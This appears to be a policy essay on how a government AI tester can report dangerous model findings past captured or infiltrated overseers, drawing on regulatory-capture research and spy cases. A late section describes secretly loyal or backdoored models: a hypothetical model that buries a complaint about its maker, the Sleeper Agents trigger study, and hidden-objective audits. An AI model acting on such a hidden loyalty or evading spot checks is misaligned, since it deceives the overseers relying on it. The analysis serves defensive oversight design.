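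The same arithmetic counts against long chains of approval. If a justified warning has to pass ten officials, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly stopping it, there is a 65% chance that it never arrives.

### Existence, severity, evidence and method

The tester can share part of her finding. It has at least four levels of detail, and some would help an attacker much more than others.

| Level | What the tester could report | What an attacker could gain |
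|---|---|---|
| Existence | The government has found a serious cyber capability in an unreleased model | A reason to look for the model |
| Severity | The model breaks into well-defended networks on most attempts, without human help | A better idea of what such models can do |
| Evidence | How the testers defended the networks, how many attempts the model made and how many failed | Some idea of which defences are weak |
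| Method | The instructions, tools and software flaws that the model used | A way to repeat the attack |

Voters and most legislators need to know only that the capability exists and how serious it is to ask what the government is doing about the model. The committee that oversees the agency also needs evidence, or it will have to take the agency's word for how serious the result is. Hardly anyone who wants Congress to know is asking the government to publish the method. The people who repair the networks need parts of it, which they can get in confidence.

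People who would withhold the finding worry mostly about disclosing the method, which contains the data hazards and much of what a developer would call a trade secret. Much of the disagreement therefore disappears once both sides specify which level of detail they mean. The tester could tell a cleared committee how often the model broke in, and through what sort of defences, without revealing the flaws it exploited.

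Some disagreement remains about the other levels. If American spies learned of a foreign model from a source in the laboratory, revealing that the government knows about the model could expose the source. A suspect shouldn't learn that an inquiry exists. Public warnings can attract attackers even when they contain no details. In these cases, officials have good reason to keep even the existence of the finding from the public, but they could still tell a few cleared legislators.

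Pozen suggests similar rules. Congress could require agencies to disclose the general kinds of action they take and their legal grounds, but not the particulars. It could also require them to give members of Congress information that the public doesn't get. He mentions Sweden, where agencies list their official documents in a register, including some they can refuse to release. He admits that Congress can't specify in advance everything it will want to know, and that too many reports would bury the important ones.

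For AI, an agency could publish each quarter the number of models that had crossed its threshold, without naming them. Few companies build such models, so readers might guess which ones had crossed it, particularly if the number was one. To reduce that risk, the agency could publish the count late, or once a year, and give the names to the committees immediately.

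## How interested parties capture an AI oversight body

An agency that gives its findings to a committee trusts the committee to use them for the public's benefit. The committee trusts the agency's testers to report what they found, even if the developer would prefer a milder report. Either body can come to serve the AI companies without anyone breaking a law. The postwar atomic energy committee had all the information it needed and still became too favorable to the nuclear industry.

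People often call any decision that pleases a company "capture." *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) argues that claims of capture rarely come with solid evidence, and it proposes a stricter standard.

### Telling capture from friendliness

By their definition, an industry captures regulation when it deliberately and repeatedly turns it away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who claims that this has happened should do three things:

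1. Say what the public interest requires, in terms specific enough that someone could show them to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's.
3. Show that the industry intended the change and did something that plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

The third requirement rules out many accusations of capture. An industry can benefit from a rule by coincidence, through an official's mistake, or because the rule is good for everyone. Getting on well with a developer's engineers doesn't by itself show that a tester has been captured.

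Carpenter and Moss illustrate the problem with a letter from 1892. Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railways' federal regulator. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, though it supervised the railways almost in name only, and that it would increasingly share the railways' views as it aged. The letter shows that one interested lawyer expected capture, but it contains no evidence of what the commission later did, although writers have quoted it ever since as proof of capture.

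The authors accept that their standard for diagnosing capture may miss some real cases. They think false diagnoses are currently the more common mistake, partly because people who see capture everywhere tend to conclude that regulation is hopeless.

Capture also comes in degrees. In strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished the regulation or replaced the agency. In weak capture, the industry's influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public still gains from having it. The difference matters to a tester deciding where to take a finding, because a weakly captured office might overlook a developer's paperwork violations but still act on a model that can break into hospital networks.

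For AI, the first requirement is probably the hardest to meet. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that one way to define the public interest is to look at the laws that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. The American testing framework rests on an executive order, and its text is secret, so outsiders have no such law to compare with officials' decisions. A critic has to propose and defend a standard, such as "testers should report every serious capability to someone with the power to act".

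Groups that compete with AI, as well as AI companies, could gain from influencing an oversight body. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central government regulator for AI, points out that AI threatens the incomes of schools, healthcare providers, financial firms, lawyers and media companies. Any of them might press a regulator to hold AI back. The paper adds that technology companies have seldom lobbied in recent decades for rules that keep out competitors. So an oversight body could also exaggerate a capability finding to please a profession that wants less competition from AI.

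### Tirole's model of a supervisor who keeps quiet

The economist Jean Tirole (1986) gave a simple account of why a supervisor might hide what he knows in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*. In his model, a principal wants a job done, an agent does it, and a supervisor watches the agent and reports to the principal. In AI testing, the principal could be Congress, the agent a developer, and the supervisor the official who decides what goes into a test report.

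The supervisor sometimes finds hard evidence about the agent and sometimes finds nothing. He can't forge evidence, but he can hide it and say that he found nothing. The principal can't tell whether he is lying, so the agent has a reason to pay the supervisor to stay silent.

Let *B* be what the agent pays for silence, *c* the cost of paying it secretly, and *r* the principal's reward for reporting. The supervisor hides the finding when

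*B* − *c* > *r*.

Later versions of the model add the cost *c*, which includes what the two sides lose by disguising the payment, for instance as a consulting fee or a job.

In variant C, the tester's superior removed her result from the report because he hoped for a job with the developer. Suppose that a delayed release would cost the developer $3 million. The job is worth $1 million more to him than staying in government, but to avoid suspicion he would have to wait a year and take a vague title, which reduces its value to him by $300,000. If he reports her result, he can expect some praise and slightly better chances of promotion, worth perhaps $50,000. He compares

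$1,000,000 − $300,000 = $700,000

with $50,000, and hides the result.

The agency could offer him $750,000 to report it. That would beat the developer's present offer, but the developer could raise its offer to nearly $3 million and still lose less than it would from the delay. To be sure of an honest report, the agency would have to offer at least $3,000,000 − $300,000 = $2.7 million, which no civil service would pay.

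The agency could instead keep the reward at $50,000 and raise the cost of secrecy to $2.95 million, perhaps through audits that made discovery likely and severe punishments for those caught. It could also make silence less valuable to the developer. If a delay cost the developer only $300,000, disguising the payment would use up the most it would offer, leaving nothing for the superior, who would do better to report.

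*A Theory of Supervision with Endogenous Transaction Costs* derives the cost of a secret deal, which earlier versions of the model had assumed. The cost depends on how much is at stake, how accurate the supervisor's information is, and how much he dislikes risk. If the supervisor didn't mind risk, the principal could let him keep the organisation's whole profit, so that he would bear the losses caused by his silence. A public testing agency doesn't make a profit, so it can't use this solution.

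This picture omits a lot. In it, the principal always wants to know the truth, but a real agency head may prefer not to hear about a problem just before a launch that the president has praised. Whoever reports the problem could then be penalized rather than rewarded.

The evidence is also more clear-cut than a real test result. A log of successful break-ins is hard evidence, but someone still has to judge how well the testers had defended the network. The superior could leave her numbers in the report but change "serious" to "needs further study". Tirole argued that a principal can't use a supervisor's reports at all if it can't verify any part of them.

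People also have motives that *B* and *r* leave out. Some officials would refuse the million dollars, and others would keep quiet without being paid because they like the developer's staff or believe the company when it says it has fixed the problem.

The formula leaves out threats too, though it is easy to add one. Suppose the developer would stop submitting models if the agency reported the finding, and the official would pay *L* to keep that from happening. He then hides the finding when

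*B* − *c* + *L* > *r*.

If *L* is large enough, he keeps quiet even when *B* and *c* are both zero. An investigator would find nothing in his bank records, because nobody paid him.

### Access and expertise

Developers take part in the American testing programme voluntarily, so they can withdraw if they dislike its findings. Even an honest tester might soften a report because she thinks, perhaps correctly, that a harsh one would end the tests. Private evaluators are in a similar position. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted the work of independent testing firms, but the Associated Press pointed out that the companies can limit those firms' access or stop using them.

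Officials also depend on developers for knowledge. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to experts, most of whom work for the dominant companies. It predicts that capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, companies know much more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. It warns people who want new AI rules quickly that a regulator that doesn't understand AI will need the industry's help from the first day.

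Some early evidence on how this works in AI policy comes from interviews. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, counted the routes of industry influence that experts raised in 17 interviews:

| Route | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing what information officials receive | 9 |
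| Officials' respect for the industry's status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The experts worried that the result would be no AI regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals over others. These counts are based on what experts mentioned in 17 sets of conversations in 2024, so we can't use them to estimate how often each route works. Experts may also notice lobbying more easily than a tester's unspoken fear of losing access. Among other remedies, Wei and colleagues recommended more technical expertise inside government and independent funding for people who study AI.

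Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) studied documents for *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* and identified 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms. The most common were attempts to influence public debate and knowledge, and the evasion or disputed interpretation of laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labour. Companies and governments often justified these by saying that regulation stifles innovation or by appealing to the national interest. Birhane and colleagues want the public to treat the problem as an emergency. Under the stricter standard of Carpenter and Moss, a company that argues against a rule has shown intent and action, but a researcher would still need to connect its argument to a change in policy.

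One worry is that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material they can't check. A second study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), looked for signs of this in 2,664 public comments on 40 American AI proposals and requests for information, but found less than the researchers expected. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared groups while holding comment length constant.

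Businesses cited fewer sources than every group except individuals. Universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many as businesses, and universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. Contributions from 38 commenters of several kinds, including universities and civil society groups, accounted for 55% of all self-citations, contrary to the study's hypothesis that businesses would rely unusually heavily on their own research. When businesses did cite their own research, 64% of the citations were to preprints, papers that hadn't yet passed peer review, compared with about 39% for universities.

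The study gives little support to the idea that the industry can capture regulators through the information in public comments alone. It measures what commenters supplied, which officials may not have used. Tran and colleagues discuss another analysis, of 854 federal rules, in which about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Trade associations also cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, so companies may be leaving the formal arguments to their associations.

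More importantly for capability findings, the public could not comment on the August 2026 testing framework, but selected companies edited a draft. If their edits weakened the framework, a study of public comments would not detect it.

### Jobs before and after office

Someone who hopes to work for a developer may start pleasing it years before it offers them a job. Such hopes are hard to observe, but researchers can measure what employers and clients pay for when they hire former officials.

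*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2010), the best-known study of this question, examines people who worked for members of Congress and then became lobbyists. Lobbyists often say that clients pay for their expertise, but critics suspect that clients pay for access to the lobbyist's old boss. Former staff would earn a lot under either explanation, so comparing their income with other people's wouldn't show which is right.

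The study therefore examined what happened to lobbyists when their former bosses left Congress. A lobbyist whose former boss retires from the Senate knows as much about tax law as before, but can no longer offer a connection to a serving senator. The study used lobbying reports from 1998 to 2008, divided into six-month periods, to follow each lobbyist over time and compare those who lost a connection with those whose former bosses were still in office. It allowed for separate trends in each party and chamber, because lobbyists with ties to a party may lose business when that party loses an election, whoever they used to work for.

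When a senator left office, lobbyists who had worked for that senator generated 24% less revenue on average, a loss of about $182,000 a year for the median lobbyist. The drop was immediate and lasting. It was substantial for lobbyists connected to senators on the finance and appropriations committees, which control taxes and spending, but there was no clear effect for those connected to members outside the most powerful committees. For lobbyists connected to House members, the simplest estimate was a drop of 8%, too small to distinguish from chance.

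These results are good evidence that clients pay for connections, but not that the clients got the laws they wanted. The Senate figure also rests on 88 lobbyists who lost a connection. The $182,000 isn't what a person lost in pay, because the study counts the full value of a contract for every lobbyist named on it. And a government tester is rather different from a senator's former aide, because a developer may want her for her engineering rather than her connections.

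Disclosure rules catch only some of this trade, so a watchdog who checked only the register of lobbyists would miss part of it. American law requires people to register if lobbying takes up at least 20% of their working time. *Shadow Lobbyists* (d'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2020) found that firms' lobbying revenue rose by 10% to 20% when former congressional officials joined them without registering as lobbyists. Another version of the paper valued the contribution of such unregistered lobbyists at $149 million.

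Federal law permanently bars a former official from representing a company to the government on a specific matter in which he participated personally and substantially. He can usually still take a job with the company and advise it behind the scenes. The superior in variant C could therefore lawfully work for the developer whose report he edited, if he hadn't traded the edit for the job.

Previous jobs can matter too, because officials bring their friends and assumptions with them. Two venture capitalists, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, led the second Trump administration's AI policy until they stepped down in 2026. The Associated Press noted that their expertise was in technology investment rather than in evaluating models. Their careers may explain some of their views but aren't evidence of capture. An agency that refused to hire anyone from the AI industry would also struggle to find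 people who could test models properly, so it would depend even more on developers.

### CAISSI and the White House

Whoever controls an oversight body's budget and appointments can influence it without altering its test reports. CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, has little protection from this. Its $10 million budget would be a small expense for any of the companies whose models it tests. In April 2026 it got a new director, who lost the job within days, and the replacement resigned after a few months. Since then, the head of its parent institute has also been its acting director, according to the Associated Press.

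An acting director with another job has less time to defend the testers, and the staff have seen how quickly a director can go. But nobody has shown that a company wanted either director out. OpenAI, one of the largest developers, has asked policymakers to give the unit more money and support. This is only weak evidence against the idea that the industry as a whole wants the unit to be ineffective, because a company might also like a testing unit that is big enough to reassure customers and too obliging to cause trouble.

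The White House has been taking a larger role in running CAISSI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information on October 12 that the administration planned to move three of the unit's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A senior Commerce official said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to manage the unit jointly.

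That would have been around April, when the unit hired and lost its director. If the date is right, the White House was helping to manage the testers before both the June order and the reported instruction to stop publishing their findings. Senator Budd addressed his letter about that instruction to the officials in the same two White House posts, so he may have been writing to the people in charge of the unit.

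Critics fear that this closeness will politicise the testers' decisions. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that the administration was presenting model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy and executive discretion. He said this pushes aside the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights, and that officials should explain such decisions in public.

The arrangement could also make misconduct harder to investigate. The Commerce Department has an inspector general, but the White House doesn't. If the superior in variant C were one of the three officials who moved, the Commerce inspector general might have trouble obtaining his later messages. An informal request by phone may leave no record.

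There is a decent case for the move. The White House official who explained it to The Information said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISSI's leaders closer to the people making decisions about AI. A tester's warning does little good if it stays in a department that can't act on it, and a unit the president cares about may get more money. Britain's experience gives this some support. Its testing body began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million and a chairman who reported directly to the prime minister, and it is still much better funded than CAISSI.

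Closeness to a president can help the testers only if he wants to hear what they find. He may well want to, since his administration has already acted against a developer by making Anthropic suspend foreign access to two models. That decision suggests that the White House does not simply do what AI companies ask. It could still be favouring some companies over others, and the public cannot tell without seeing the test results.

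The president also has a legitimate claim to direct a unit of the Commerce Department, because voters elected him. Political control is capture only if an interested party is using it for its own ends. The public evidence about CAISI is incomplete at every step of Carpenter and Moss's standard.

| What a claim of capture needs | What the public knows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A standard for the public interest | Critics want expert findings and public explanations | A law saying what CAISSI must test and publish |
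| A shift towards the industry's interests | Developers no longer face public reports from the unit | An example of a finding that someone changed or buried to help a developer |
| Intent and action by the industry | Selected companies edited the draft testing framework | Evidence that a company sought the end of the reports or the White House's larger role |

Much of what the public does know comes from anonymous sources. The account of the informal reporting line to the White House is from two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press. The AP had a good reason to withhold their names, which was to protect current staff from repercussions, and it said they knew about the continuing conversations. But they no longer worked for the government, and readers can't judge how they learned of the conversations or whether they had a grievance. Their account, as published, doesn't establish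 what the staff report or whether anybody has changed a result.

The report of the planned move relies on different sources, including officials then serving in the White House and the Commerce Department. They were closer to the decision, but officials in each office had a reason to blame the other office for any trouble. Reuters couldn't immediately reach either institution for comment. The two news reports are consistent enough that a growing White House role is quite likely. An inspector general or a committee could learn much more by comparing successive drafts of CAISI's test reports and asking who requested each change.

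### AI money in the 2026 elections

Congressional committees could ask for those drafts, but AI companies and their leaders have been spending heavily to influence who gets elected to Congress. Much of the money goes to super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them.

The largest sums disclosed or announced by early 2026 were these:

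- **Leading the Future**, a super PAC network that opposes strict state rules on AI, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife Anna.
- **Meta** was reported to be putting $65 million into state elections through its own groups.
- **Anthropic** announced in February that it had given $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

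These figures total $210 million, 21 times CAISSI's current annual budget. They mix money raised with money pledged and predate most of the campaign, so they are a poor guide to what the groups had spent by November.

The donors don't all want the same thing. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress, while Anthropic gave money to the other side of the debate over such laws. A committee leader who owes his seat to one group might misuse a capability finding, either by being too gentle with one developer or by being too eager to embarrass its rival.

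The effect of such money is harder to determine. In 2003 the political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 studies of campaign contributions and found little consistent effect on how legislators voted. Contributions may do more to give donors access to legislators. In a later experiment by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, an advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. Attendees were about three times as likely to meet a member of Congress or a senior aide when the group revealed that they were donors. Neither study was about super PACs, which can frighten a legislator by spending money to support an opponent.

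A developer can use a hearing to explain away an alarming test. The tester can discuss her classified result only through a few channels, so the company may give the committee its own version before she can give hers.

She can check some of this before she chooses a recipient. Federal election records list a super PAC's donors and the candidates it spent money to support or oppose. But if the money passed through a nonprofit that keeps its donors secret, the records may show only the nonprofit's name.

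## When the recipient of a secret is compromised

A tester can learn from election records which companies have spent money to help a committee leader, but those records won't reveal infiltration. An oversight body is infiltrated when someone inside it secretly serves an outside party, or when an outsider has covert access to its systems. Infiltration also takes fewer people than capture through money and careers. A company that wanted a committee of fifteen to ignore a finding might need eight sympathetic members, whereas one spy on the staff could read the finding and pass it on even if every member were honest.

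Reporting to an infiltrated body can be worse than not reporting at all. A captured inspector general may ignore a complaint, which does little new harm. But in variant B, where the developer lied in writing, a compromised aide could tell the developer which files contradict its statements before an investigator has asked for them.

### Volkov's offer

In the late summer of 1945 Konstantin Volkov, a Soviet intelligence officer posing as a vice-consul in Istanbul, offered to defect to Britain. Channel 4's *How MI6 failed to spot the mole in its ranks*, which draws on released government files, says he wanted asylum and £50,000, though accounts of the sum differ. In return he would name 250 Soviet agents in Britain and 314 in Turkey. He said seven of them worked in British intelligence, and one was acting as head of a section of the counter-espionage service in London.

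Volkov asked the British not to telegraph about him, because he believed Moscow could read their messages. His offer went to London by diplomatic bag and reached Stewart Menzies, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. Menzies gave it to Kim Philby, the officer in charge of anti-Soviet work. Philby had been a Soviet agent since 1934 and fitted the description of the section head.

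By Philby's account, quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Konstantin Volkov*, Menzies told him to keep the papers strictly to himself. Philby warned Moscow and got himself sent to Istanbul to handle the case. He arrived on September 26, which was 22 days after Volkov had come to the consulate, and blamed the delay on leave arrangements. By then Soviet agents had seized Volkov and his wife, and the authorities in Moscow executed them both. Philby later admitted to an MI6 officer that he had told the Russians about Volkov, according to The National Archives' *Confessions from the Cambridge Five*.

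Philby was a practised liar, so his version of the conversation with Menzies may be wrong. If it is right, the British followed sensible rules throughout. They avoided the telegraph, sent the matter to their specialist and told nobody who didn't need to know. These precautions protected the offer from eavesdroppers and gossips, but left Philby, a Soviet agent, in sole charge of it. Menzies could still have noticed that an offer to expose a section head in counter-espionage should not go to anyone who held such a post.

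### Robert Hanssen

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied on and off for the Soviet Union and then Russia from 1979 to 2001. *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, 2003) calls him the most damaging spy in the bureau's history. He gave away the identities of dozens of human sources, at least three of whom were executed.

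The best-known story about Hanssen is that the FBI asked him to find the mole when he was the mole. According to Random House's page for *Spy*, a book by the journalist David Wise, he directed a study of moles in the FBI while working for the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service. In the public findings, the inspector general doesn't say that Hanssen had this job, but does describe a study of old allegations. By late 1988 that study had got only as far as leads from the 1960s, and the bureau abandoned it the next year.

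It is better established that Hanssen gave the KGB what the FBI knew about moles. Pluta's *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint, Arrest Warrant and Search Warrants*, the FBI's sworn case for arresting Hanssen, lists a top secret review among the papers Hanssen handed over in July 1988. The review covered years of allegations by defectors and recruited Soviet officials that Soviet spies had penetrated American intelligence.

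The affidavit also describes how Hanssen ruined an investigation. On April 28, 1989, the FBI opened a secret inquiry into Felix Bloch, a State Department official who had spoken by telephone to a Soviet spy living in Austria under a false identity. Hanssen told the KGB about the inquiry on May 22. A month later, a caller told Bloch that the spy could not see him because he was sick and "a contagious disease is suspected". FBI agents questioned Bloch that day and the next, but he denied spying, and prosecutors never charged him.

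Honest recipients failed too. In August 1990 Hanssen's brother-in-law Mark Wauck, also an FBI agent, heard that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash in a dresser drawer. He reported this to a supervisor in Chicago, who dismissed it. Wauck and the supervisor later remembered the conversation differently, but the inspector general concluded that Wauck had said enough to justify following up. The FBI had no rule requiring supervisors to pass on such reports and no office that collected them.

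The bureau was also reluctant to suspect its own people. In the 1990s it spent years investigating an innocent CIA officer for Hanssen's crimes. In the spring of 1999 Hanssen came across that investigation in the FBI's computer system, found the officer's name within a day, and decided to warn the Russians.

Known spies are rare. *A Review of FBI Security Programs* (2002) reports that courts convicted 80 employees of the federal government and its contractors of espionage between 1982 and 1999. About four million people had some access to secrets in the mid-1980s, so that is roughly one conviction for every 50,000 of them. The tester in variant D, who suspects that the aide taking her report works for the developer, should probably start by assuming that he doesn't.

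But spies don't end up in their jobs at random. Hanssen arranged his transfer to Soviet counterintelligence and told the inspector general that he found a later post "overwhelmingly attractive" because of what he could read there. An office that collects reports about the most dangerous AI models would attract the same sort of person, so the odds there are likely worse than one in 50,000.

### Senator Menendez

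In July 2024 a jury convicted Senator Robert Menendez of New Jersey on 16 counts, including bribery and acting as an agent of Egypt while in public office. He had chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, whose leaders can hold up arms sales.

Some of the charges against Menendez concerned 2018, when he was the committee's senior Democrat. Prosecutors said that he asked the State Department for the number and nationalities of people working at the American embassy in Cairo, and sent the answer to his future wife. She passed it to a businessman, Wael Hana, who passed it to an Egyptian official. The information wasn't classified, but the department considered it sensitive. Prosecutors also said that Menendez secretly drafted a letter for Egypt asking his fellow senators to release $300 million in aid.

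Menendez is serving an 11-year sentence and has appealed. At a hearing on September 24, 2026, his lawyers argued that the Constitution's speech or debate clause protected his actions, as Warren (2026) reported in *Ex-NJ Sen. Bob Menendez trying to get his 'gold bars' corruption conviction*. They also complained that a laptop the jurors used while deliberating held inadmissible evidence. The appeals court doesn't appear to have ruled yet. The same clause protected Senator Gravel when he read out the Pentagon Papers. A broad ruling for Menendez would make it harder to prosecute a legislator who sells what he learns in office.

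The Menendez case matters here because he was a committee chair, the person a tester might naturally go to if they distrusted the committee's staff. A jury found that he had secretly worked for a foreign government, though nobody has shown that he passed on classified information.

### The Senate's computers

In 2009 the Senate Intelligence Committee began to examine how the CIA had detained and interrogated terrorism suspects. The agency would not send its files to the Senate, so the committee's staff had to read them in a building the CIA leased in Virginia, on a network the CIA had set up. The agency agreed to stay out of the staff's part of the network.

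In January 2014 CIA officials suspected that the Senate Intelligence Committee's staff had an internal CIA review that the agency had never meant to give them, and went looking for it. That July the CIA's inspector general reported that five employees, two lawyers and three computer specialists, had improperly entered the staff's shared drive or caused others to. Security officers had also searched the staff's emails on the network by keyword and read some of them. The agency had reported the staff to the Justice Department for possible crimes, based on information the inspector general found to be inaccurate.

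John Brennan, the CIA's director, had publicly dismissed the accusation in March, but he apologised to the committee's leaders after the inspector general's findings. The Justice Department prosecuted nobody. A board Brennan appointed recommended no punishments, partly because the two sides had never written down clear rules for the network. The board had a point, since the agency was responsible for the secrets on its own computers, but that responsibility also gave its officials a reason to look at the committee's work whenever they feared a leak.

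If a CIA employee had been confiding in the committee's staff at the time, their emails on that network could have identified her to the agency, even without a spy on the committee.

### Checking the people

Investigators check the finances, foreign contacts and past conduct of committee staff before the staff can read secrets. Members of Congress get access by virtue of their office, without these checks. This difference makes sense, because if the executive could refuse a legislator a clearance, it could choose which legislators oversee it.

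Voters and party colleagues are therefore the only check on members, and neither is in a good position to detect a foreign agent. In 2017, jurors failed to reach a verdict on Menendez in an unrelated corruption trial. Prosecutors then dropped the case, and within weeks he was again his party's senior member on the committee.

Vetting can also fail when it does take place. The FBI found nothing alarming about Hanssen when it hired him in 1976, and it didn't reinvestigate him until 1996. The investigators could not see his personnel file or credit reports, mostly interviewed people he had suggested, and never interviewed him.

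He never took a polygraph test either. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames took two while spying for Moscow and passed both. In 2003 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, explained why such tests screen employees poorly. It imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and assumed the test was generously accurate. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 innocent people, while one that failed only about 40 innocent people would miss eight of the ten spies.

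Hanssen told the inspector general that financial disclosure would have deterred him more than any other measure. The FBI never asked him for it, and he put thousands of dollars of KGB cash into a savings account in his own name, a block from the bureau's headquarters. Senators have to disclose their finances every year, but that didn't stop Menendez. FBI agents found more than $480,000 in cash in his home in 2022. A disclosure form deters people mainly if someone compares it with their bank records and spending. Disclosure would have done little to deter Philby, who spied out of conviction.

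### Controlling what they read

Need-to-know limits reduce what one spy can take, but the FBI hardly enforced them. Hanssen wandered into meetings uninvited and learned secrets over lunch. When a task force tried to find out how the Soviets had identified two KGB officers who were secretly helping the FBI, it couldn't list the FBI employees who had seen the officers' files. But strict limits can keep investigators from information they need. The commission noted that the bureau had recently removed some restrictions from its main case system because they were hindering the inquiry into the September 11 attacks.

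Reviewing access logs is the defence most likely to have caught Hanssen. He repeatedly searched the case system for his own name and address to see whether the FBI suspected him. The system could record such searches, but nobody reviewed the records unless there was already an allegation against someone. The commission thought an auditing programme "would surely have flagged" him.

An outside body should review the logs. Two years after Hanssen's arrest, the FBI still relied on the agents in charge of each case to check who had opened that case's files, and the inspector general criticised this. On the CIA's network, three of the five employees who broke the rules were computer specialists, so logs that only the CIA could read would have done little to reassure the Senate.

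Even a careful auditor can't tell a spy from a colleague if both read what their jobs require. According to the commission, Hanssen mostly took papers he received in the normal course of work. A committee aide who opens a tester's report is doing his job, and the log would look the same whether or not he called the developer afterwards.

Under two-person handling, nobody can open, copy or dispose of a sensitive item alone. The NSA introduced a version for its system administrators after Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013. In 1945, a second officer with access to Volkov's papers might have questioned the three-week delay in reaching Istanbul.

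The rule works better against suppression than against leaks. Suppose one handler in a thousand is a spy. With two handlers, chosen independently, the chance that a spy sees the report roughly doubles, to about one in 500. The chance that both are spies, and can bury it together, falls to one in a million. In practice, the second handler may defer to the first. Several FBI managers had serious doubts about the case against the innocent CIA officer, yet the report they let go to the Justice Department expressed none.

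An oversight body can also keep its work on systems that the agency it oversees does not run. If the Senate had done this, the CIA's staff could have reached its shared drive only by breaking into another branch's computers. Congress's own systems have weaknesses too. In 2024 the Library of Congress told legislators that a foreign adversary had obtained emails between congressional offices and some Library staff.

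### When the developer supplies the tools

People who oversee AI companies may come to depend on those companies' AI. An aide with 400 pages of test logs to read before a Thursday hearing, for example, would find it useful. Developers have been keen to supply it. In August 2025, Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of the federal government for a dollar.

The simplest danger is that the developer could see what its overseers are doing. If the aide pastes the tester's complaint into a model that runs on the developer's servers, the complaint is then on the accused company's computers. A contract can forbid the company's staff to look, but they could break it, as the CIA broke its agreement to keep out of the Senate's files.

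A more speculative danger is that the tool itself was built to serve someone else. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) call this a secret loyalty, meaning that an AI system appears to work for its users while advancing the interests of a hidden person or group. They are mainly concerned with seizures of power. They argue that a few people at a leading developer could train such a loyalty into systems that a government or its armed forces later adopt, and that those systems might then pass it on to successors they help build.

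Misleading an inspector general would require much less. Suppose her office receives 400 complaints and asks a model to rank them by urgency. A disloyal model could rank 399 of them fairly and put the one about its maker near the bottom. Spot checks would probably miss this. If a model misbehaves on one document in 10,000, the chance of catching it by checking 1,000 documents at random is

1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 10%.

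The office would do better to test the model on purpose, by submitting the same complaint several times with different companies' names in it. But a clever saboteur could anticipate that and have the model respond only to a detail the testers wouldn't think to include.

*Sleeper Agents* (2024) showed that models can hide behaviour in this way. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The usual safety training didn't reliably remove this behaviour, and one kind taught models to recognise the trigger more precisely. The researchers planted the behaviour themselves, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often anyone does this in practice.

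A later experiment is more encouraging about detection. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, gave a model a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could inspect the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth could only question the model, and it failed. A committee that subscribes to a commercial model would normally be in the fourth team's position.

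There is no public evidence that any developer has supplied a government with a secretly loyal model. The closest known case is from May 2025, when Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. Users noticed the behaviour almost at once because it affected everyone. A change that affected only how a model handled complaints about one company would have been much harder to spot.

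An oversight body can run a model on its own machines, which keeps the developer from reading its questions but doesn't remove a loyalty already trained into the model. It can use a rival company's model, though the rival might want the finding exaggerated. For something as short as a tester's complaint, it can have a person read the original. Before filing a complaint, the tester can ask whether a person will read it and, if not, whose software will handle it.

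## Reporting systems that work when a recipient is compromised

A tester who can't be sure that any one recipient is honest could send her finding to several. Each extra recipient makes it less likely that everyone will suppress the finding, but more likely that someone will pass it to the developer or a foreign government.

### How many people to tell

Suppose each of *k* recipients suppresses a report with probability *q* and leaks it with probability *p*, independently of the others. All of them suppress it with probability *q*^*k*, and at least one leaks it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If suppression does harm *S* and a leak does harm *L*, the expected loss is

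*S* × *q*^*k* + *L* × [1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*].

If *q* is 30%, *p* is 5% and *S* is 100, the best number of recipients depends on how bad a leak would be.

| Recipients | All suppress it | At least one leaks it | Expected loss if a leak costs 100 | Expected loss if a leak costs 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100 | 100 |
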